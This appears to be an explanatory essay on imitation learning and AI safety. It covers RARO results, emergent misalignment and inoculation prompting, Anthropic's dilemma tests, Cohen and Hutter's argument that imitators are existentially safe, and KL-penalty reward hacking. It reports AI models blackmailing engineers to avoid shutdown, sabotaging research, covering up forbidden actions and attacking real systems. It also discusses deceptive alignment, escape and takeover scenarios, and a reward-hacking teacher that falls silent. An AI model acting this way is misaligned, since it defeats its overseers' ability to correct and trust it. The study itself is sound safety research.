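| Method | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poetry, preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Invented working | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not available |

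RARO nearly matched the answer checker on Countdown, but at all three model sizes it was 7 to 10 points behind on DeepMath. Its lead over fine-tuning also depends on how many tokens the model can write. With a limit of 256 tokens on Countdown, it solved 33.1 per cent of the problems, fewer than the fine-tuned model. At 4,096 tokens it solved 61.3 per cent, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7. RARO's model had learned to try a combination, note that the result was too high or too low, and try another. Because it can't delete tokens, it needs to write more to recover from a mistake this way.

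The critic is also useful after training. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 58 to 68 per cent.

RARO takes more compute than cloning. The model has to generate its own answers throughout training, and the 7-billion-parameter version used 32 GPUs, compared with 8 for fine-tuning. Each step was 15 to 32 per cent slower than in reinforcement learning with an answer checker, and RARO needed more steps on Countdown. Its accuracy also depends on how the game between the policy and the critic is set up. On DeepMath with the smallest model, RARO scored 41.3 per cent and fine-tuning 35.7. RARO's score fell to 35.9 without the critic's written reasoning, and to 35.4 without the store of earlier answers, because the policy then cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. On poetry, the rewards of both players swung up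 and down even with the full method.

Poetry is the best test of RARO's purpose because it is the only one of the three tasks without a checkable answer, but its result is also the hardest to interpret. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the poems, so the 25 per cent figure measures how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the poet's. The critic also does not provide an account of what the poets were trying to do. Cai and colleagues say that the answers it prefers may change greatly during training, and that they could not easily extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations.

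### What the insecure code taught

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that appears nowhere in the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

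The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for it for a legitimate educational purpose. Training on these examples did not produce the effect, and neither did training on secure code. The educational control changed only the states and kept the demonstrated actions the same, so the insecure code alone can't be responsible.

A natural explanation is that the model inferred something about the assistant in the examples. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program probably means harm, while someone who writes the same program for a class is being helpful. As with the courier's detour, the same action could have either of two purposes.

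Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a simpler mechanism that might account for the control. Their technique adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves that instruction out when the model is used. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model went on to answer unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

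The log loss suggests why. The push that a training example gives to the recorded token's score is one minus the probability the model already gives that token, regardless of anyone's purpose. Suppose the recorded answer is in Spanish. If nobody has asked for Spanish, the model might start a Spanish answer with probability 0.01, so the push is 0.99. If an instruction to use Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, and training has little left to change.

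On this account, the educational request is an accidental inoculation. An ordinary helpful assistant would supply insecure code if a user asked for it, so the example is no longer surprising. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational version resembled inoculated ones. Some instructions could still bring out misaligned behaviour in both. The control therefore changed both the apparent purpose of the code and how predictable it was.

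### Character or surprise

The same researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. This is the result that surprise alone explains least well. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples substantially reduced the misalignment, as it did for insecure code.

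That instruction isn't about music, so it can make recorder solos less surprising only if the model already associates malice with peculiar tastes or with being contrary in general. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the examples and that the instruction explains it away. The two accounts are therefore partly compatible, with surprise determining how much the model changes and its associations from pretraining determining what else changes.

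The effect of the instruction's wording fits this explanation. With insecure code, a prompt describing an assistant whose code often contains subtle errors prevented the wider misalignment, but a very similar prompt about an assistant that writes code, with no mention of errors, didn't. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. The corresponding prompt for "Alice" and capital letters had a much weaker effect.

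Evidence from inside the models also supports the idea of something like a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict which models would become misaligned. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

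Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features. Strengthening individual features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought misbehaviour close to its normal rate. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from this content reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the original human-written documents did not.

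This difference makes sense if the model is learning what the assistant is like, since a villainous answer to a user's question is evidence about the assistant in a way that a villain in a novel is not. But the difference could also arise just because question-and-answer pairs look more like the test questions.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. This can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also saw it in models that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as shifting the assistant towards a darker one.

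If the model does adopt a character, that character isn't always coherent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of narrowly harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others did so but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A deceitful character might also claim to be aligned, so this doesn't rule out the idea that the model adopts a character, but it makes "the model became a villain" too simple a description.

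There is good evidence that models generalise from examples using learned associations about what kinds of speaker do what, but much weaker evidence that they infer a purpose. The planner-and-reward problem from the previous section remains, since the same examples fit a malicious assistant, an incompetent one and one following an unusual instruction. Pretraining on human text gives the model a strong prior about which of these is likely, perhaps including some of the shared assumptions people use to judge one another. But this prior can lead a model from examples about recorder solos to malice, so it is not a dependable guide to what the people who wrote the examples wanted.

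Inoculation also has limits. The trait stays in the model, where other prompts can bring it out, and developers need some idea of which trait they want to avoid in order to choose the instruction. Tan and colleagues tested the technique only with supervised fine-tuning.

### Demonstrating reasons as well as actions

Developers also want good behaviour to generalise. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma. In one, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the engineer responsible. In another it can sabotage research, and in the third it can frame someone for a crime. The first results below are averages over all three tests for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

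| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row shows ordinary cloning on cases like the test. All of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an assistant declining to do the wrong thing, yet training on them removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues generated the answers with an extra instruction about values such as honesty and openness, then deleted the instruction before training. These answers ended in the same kind of action but were more likely to discuss its ethics.

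The advice examples were the least like the test but worked best for the amount of data. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, whereas in the test the model has to act by itself. The improvement came from how the answers were written rather than from the subject of the conversations. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 per cent, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

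The methods differed more in tests on other situations. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misalignment on the held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues also compared models on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, and the one trained on advice did best on overall misaligned behaviour. They also cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Cloning good answers to a test can therefore make things worse in one respect, because the test no longer detects a problem that remains.

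A second set of experiments used documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that, where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story might. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

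They therefore tried to change what the model expects of AI characters. They trained base models on generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, then on general conversation data. With a large set of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. (The starting rate is higher than in the table because this is a different experiment.) The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. In another experiment, on a smaller class of model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

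This seems to conflict with Vetter and colleagues' finding that villain stories alone don't reliably make a model misbehave, but the set-ups differ in ways that could matter. Anthropic's stories were specifically about AI, and its researchers used tens of millions of tokens of generated text, then trained the model to converse.

Documents also taught the contents of the constitution better than conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this may be because examples also imply something about the speaker. If the assistant in a training conversation states a fact the model hasn't seen before, the model might learn the fact, or it might equally learn that the assistant makes things up.

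Training language models on human examples is still mostly behavioural cloning with the log loss, but written demonstrations can include explanations, whereas a recording of a courier's steering doesn't include the reason for a detour. When an explanation is included, the learner has to predict it as well as the action, which provides evidence that actions alone lack. The learner still may not act for the stated reason, since it can learn to write good explanations simply as another behaviour to imitate.

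The experiments don't show which of these happened. The answers with reasoning may also have been better in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to fully understand why their methods work. After training on the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. In the limited set of situations tested, training on reasons and character generalised better than training on actions, but Anthropic has since replaced the models used with more capable ones.

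Seven months later, an update from Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which include a clear example of poor generalisation and some exceptions, and it suggests that good generalisation is still not typical.

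Lindsey also reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes the model's written explanation weaker evidence of what produced an action. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, partly to find out why Claude has sometimes attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up having done things it wasn't allowed to do.

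## Would a system that copies humans be safe?

A copy of a person should share that person's limits. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a better courier, but some AI safety researchers count it as an advantage. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a supervised learner trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

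1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction.
2. A sufficiently advanced imitator is hard to tell apart from a human.
3. A system that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would be easy to tell apart from any human.
4. An advanced imitator will therefore very probably not do this.

Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees, because training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that is safe in this sense. They then restate six arguments for the opposite view in their own words and answer each one, though the restatements don't always match the originals.

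### Copying people who plan

People plan, so a good copy of a person may have to plan too. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that a flexible model trained on human decisions, if it favours simple explanations, should come to approximate the process behind those decisions, including planning. But we shouldn't expect it to learn that process exactly, so it might plan towards something the person didn't want. Planners with very different goals can all gain from acquiring resources and avoiding interference.

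Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or whose satisfaction has an upper limit. A system that imitates this person might learn the planning without the limit.

Suppose the courier thinks only as far as the end of the shift, but the trainee learns a planner that minimises driving time over all future shifts. On an ordinary morning, both take the river road. Now suppose the van contains some "road closed" signs. The planner would spend an hour putting them up to keep other traffic off the river road for months, which the courier would never do.

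In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "accomplish X" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so the learner mistakes some human actions for optimal ones and then pursues X optimally, by taking control of humanity if necessary. They reject this mistake as implausible because the learner has to fit all its data, and a model that copies humans in most contexts but optimises in a few would be needlessly complicated. No human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of achieving a goal. If a small change to the model would fit the data better, training will probably make that change.

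That fully answers the version they wrote. Krueger's own version needs only a planner that acts like the person in the recordings and differently elsewhere, so human actions don't have to look optimal. The reply still answers part of Krueger's version.

Suppose the far-sighted planner's program is 10 bits shorter, because it leaves out the rule about shifts. A learner that halves a program's prior probability for every extra bit starts out favouring the far-sighted planner by 1,024 to 1. Suppose also that this planner would leave the signs in the van only one morning in ten. Each morning the courier has the signs and doesn't use them then divides those odds by ten. After four such mornings, the learner favours the correct planner by about 10 to 1.

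Human records include many people passing up small chances to gain power, so they can rule out many ruthless planners. But mornings without signs in the van don't change the odds. If the trainee later gains control of the town's traffic lights, which no courier ever had, the recordings may not determine what it does with them, because planners that act the same way with road signs can act differently with traffic lights.

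Krueger was very uncertain about how much the problem matters and noted that small mistakes in copying might be harmless. The post also suggests restricting the model so that it can't learn to plan, though such a model would presumably copy people poorly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 tweet, which Cohen and Hutter quote, that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or working out how to reach a goal must contain those abilities somewhere. In their reconstruction of his argument, the goal-directed part of the system then discovers that controlling humans is the best way to reach its ends, and takes control of them.

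They reject this last step for two reasons. First, predicting people requires only the slightly lazy planning that people do. Second, a planning subroutine only computes a plan, given a goal, the available actions and their effects. If it works out which emails to send to get computers manufactured, no computers will be made unless something sends those emails.

This argument holds for a system that only makes predictions. It is less reassuring when developers connect the system's output to an email account, because the simulated person's plan is then carried out. Safety again depends on whether a human would choose that plan. Yudkowsky's original claim that the system has the ability also still holds, and later training could put that ability to other uses.

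### Goals inside a predictor

Two of the objections concern a part of the system that acquires its own goals. The older one comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which argues that even a superintelligent machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, which information to acquire and how to improve its own code.

Cohen and Hutter adapt this to imitation. Good prediction may require deciding where to direct attention, in which case some component would make those decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. That component might then infer that it could predict better with all of humanity's resources.

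Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that the component would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world. It could use a model that covers only what happens inside the computation, up to the moment the prediction comes out, or one that also covers how the computation changes the world. Both fit everything the component has observed, but the first is much simpler. A good predictor of humans may already know a lot about Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter argue that this knowledge isn't enough for choosing between actions, which requires a model of what would happen after actions the component never takes.

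The reply works well for a system that learns from a fixed set of recordings and stops after each prediction. It is weaker if the system's own outputs change what it sees next during training, because a model that ignores those effects would fit the data worse.

The other objection comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, training might produce a network containing a subagent with its own goal. The subagent would know that training will alter it if it imitates badly, so it would imitate well until deployment and then pursue its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and they claimed only that it might happen.

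Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples are about reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also doubt that a subagent would come to believe that the world continues after the next training update, because that belief doesn't help it predict the next human action.

Their most interesting reply is that training should repurpose the subagent's parameters. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output, which a component that always says "yes" would do equally well. The subagent can't prevent its parameters from being repurposed by behaving well, because its one sensible choice, to approve, doesn't let it control how thousands of parameters change.

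Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive because it depends on the network's design. The subagent and the imitator might share parameters. Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent's abilities to fade even then, much as a network trained on both images and music would lose its musical ability if it were no longer trained on music. But if Krueger is right, imitating people constantly requires planning, so the subagent's planning ability might stay in use while its particular goal faded. The argument makes deception look less likely in a pure imitator but doesn't rule it out.

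### Mistaking who is acting

An imitator also has to work out whose behaviour it is predicting. In the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Branwen, 2022), a program called HQU reads a dialogue about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. HQU's history resembles Clippy's, so it assigns a 0.001 per cent probability to being Clippy. It starts acting slightly more like Clippy, takes this as further evidence and eventually escapes onto the internet.

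Cohen and Hutter object that human data is better explained as actions produced by humans on Earth than as part of a story about a superintelligence, unless the prompt begins such a story. Even then, a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a novelist's villain would fail even if the novelist's keyboard controlled real machines.

This argument works against the claim that a faithful copy of a human author would take over. It doesn't fully answer Branwen's story, because the program in it also trains on rewards, and the prospect of an enormous reward is what makes acting like Clippy attractive.

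Prompts that call for a dangerous character are a harder case than the reply suggests. Cohen and Hutter accept that someone could deliberately prompt for such a character, as with ChaosGPT. People know how to commit fraud and break into computers, although novelists can't describe a working plan for world domination. A model trained on many writers can also give a thriller's villain a chemist's knowledge, which few thriller writers have. Fine-tuning on narrow examples can produce a malicious character that nobody asked for, as the previous section described.

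The strangest of the six arguments, which Christiano published in 2016, concerns an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction. It predicts using every computer program that could have produced the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs describe universes, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of those universes.

Christiano retold the argument as a story in the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). A civilisation notices that its physics is unusually simple and suspects that it exists inside somebody's prediction. It uses a tiny share of its resources to produce data that match what important predictors observe. Once the predictors rely on these data because they have been accurate, the civilisation can insert a well-timed false prediction. An imitator that relied on that prediction would then take an action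 it wrongly expected a human to take. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers this possible but not likely for the AI systems that people will actually build.

They reject the claim that such a hypothesis is simple. "Intelligent beings are broadcasting data from an important world" includes everything in "the data come from an important world" and adds the beings. Leaving the beings out should give a shorter program and therefore a more probable one.

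Christiano answered in the comments that picking out one camera on Earth takes a very long description. He said a civilisation could write its message somewhere much easier to specify, such as the most energetic events in its universe, and could use many such places at once. Cohen replied that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe the program outputs. A small example with 80 output instructions and three settings for each has about $10^{38}$ possibilities.

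Neither persuaded the other. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former sceptic, concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed but requires a lot to be true. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. The paper tentatively concludes that the ideal predictor is probably safe from such manipulation in practice. Cohen and Hutter's reply doesn't settle the objection, but it is the least pressing of the six because no computer can run the ideal predictor.

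### Powers no human has had

Matthew Barnett raised the most damaging objection to the first premise, which isn't among the six, in a discussion under Grilo's forum post about the paper (2024). He argued that nobody has ever controlled humanity because nobody has been able to. We have no data on what people would do with such power, so we can't infer from history that a faithful copy would turn it down.

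Vasco Grilo replied that most people wouldn't want it, since someone who received $10 million would do better to invest the money than to take big risks for $10 trillion, and people usually gain power gradually. Barnett thought many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and would be surprised if fewer than one in ten wanted to. Both relied on intuition, which supports Barnett's point about the missing data.

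The claim about extinction is better supported, since Barnett and Grilo both expect very few people to choose it. But Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some extremists want mass death or even extinction, so safety depends on whom the system copies. Grilo expects such groups to lack the money to train leading models. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion would also hold if the system copied a tyrant who kept everyone alive, though few people would call that safe.

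Barnett agrees that imitation is probably safe, but on the grounds that imitators won't be very powerful. That isn't guaranteed either. Suppose a document gives a large number and then its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the factors, but a model that predicts the text in order has to find them. Training on human text can therefore reward abilities that the writers lacked.

Copies can also be fast and numerous. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* presents this as a benefit, because a faithful simulation of a person, run at high speed, could serve as an effectively superhuman safety researcher. A hundred thousand copies at 50 times human speed would do 5 million person-years of work in a year. But the first premise is about individuals, and no individual has ever had a workforce that large. Groups of ordinary people have conquered continents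 and built nuclear weapons. The copies would also be poor at checking one another, because they would share any blind spots the original person has.

The second premise also has a gap that matters when many copies are running. Christiano doubted that exact mimicry is achievable, and a copy that is nearly perfect on average can still occasionally do terrible things. Suppose that in one episode out of a million, the imitator does something catastrophic that no human would do. This adds only $\ln(1/0.999999)$, or about 0.000001, to the KL divergence with the human's distribution first, as in the log loss. No ordinary test would detect it, but 100,000 copies running ten episodes a day would produce one catastrophe a day on average.

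### After reinforcement learning

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that imitate humans. They regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

Current language models aren't clearly on the safe side of that line. They start as imitators, but developers then train them by reinforcement learning, which can reward an action no human would take. The second premise then has no support, because training no longer pushes the system towards human behaviour wherever something else scores higher.

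The usual safeguard is to penalise the agent for moving away from the imitator it started as, which developers call the base policy. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the agent's distribution first, anything the base policy never does is infinitely costly, which seems to be exactly what safety requires. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that it can fail when the base policy is only a learned approximation of the people it copies.

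Suppose people never do X, but the imitator hasn't seen enough data to exclude it and gives it a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence from the people to the imitator is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01, so the imitator is an excellent copy. An agent that always does X has a divergence from the imitator of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the agent is allowed a divergence from the imitator of up to 5, it can do X every time, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

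### How an agent exploits what an imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this for an imitator based on Solomonoff induction. For every program that might describe the demonstrator, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then starts maximising the reward. If describing the event and the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the first. Recordings from before the event can't change that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until then.

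Suppose $\Delta$ is 20. The imitator by itself would follow the switching program only about one time in a million. A reward-seeking agent can follow it every time, with a total divergence of roughly 20 bits (13.9 in the natural-logarithm units used above). It incurs this divergence once and can then pursue the reward for the rest of its life.

The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were. More demonstrations help only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event still unprecedented takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

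They also tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher's side. The reward was another program's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The teacher had a fixed limit on KL divergence for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 in natural-logarithm units, instead of a penalty.

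With an allowance of 20, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then output nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. Starting the silence used up much of the allowance, but continuing it used almost none, because the base model assigns high probability to continuing a pattern. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more replies. With an allowance of 10, it got the same result only part of the time.

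When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-unit teacher 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-unit teacher 85 per cent. A 10-unit allowance lets the agent always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing even that often, so the agent probably differed more from real people than from the base model that imitates them.

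Lengthening the conversations without changing the total allowance didn't make empty replies less common, and with the larger allowance it made them more common. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total divergence.

The experiment is small, the model is old, and a teacher staying silent is not a catastrophe. The experiment also didn't test one step of the theory, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple. But the agent did find a simple pattern, unlike human behaviour, that its base model hadn't ruled out.

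Readers debated the paper when Cohen and colleagues posted it on the forum LessWrong.

 

One reader argued that a system able to extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably also extrapolate normal human behaviour to it. Another answered that rewards extrapolate further, since people would reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never take themselves. A tight penalty would also block those steps.

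The first reader's point doesn't remove the problem. An imitator can correctly predict what people normally do and still leave a one-in-a-million chance of something else, which is all the agent needs. A third comment compared the silent teacher to the tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to individual tokens. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

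Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the base policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

Their own remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model of the courier gives the river road a probability of 0.8 and the bridge 0.2, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the river road with probability 0.6 and the bridge with probability 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the courier what to do.

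If the true model is in the set, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do remains forbidden. Requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, and an agent constrained this way would still need a person available to answer its questions.
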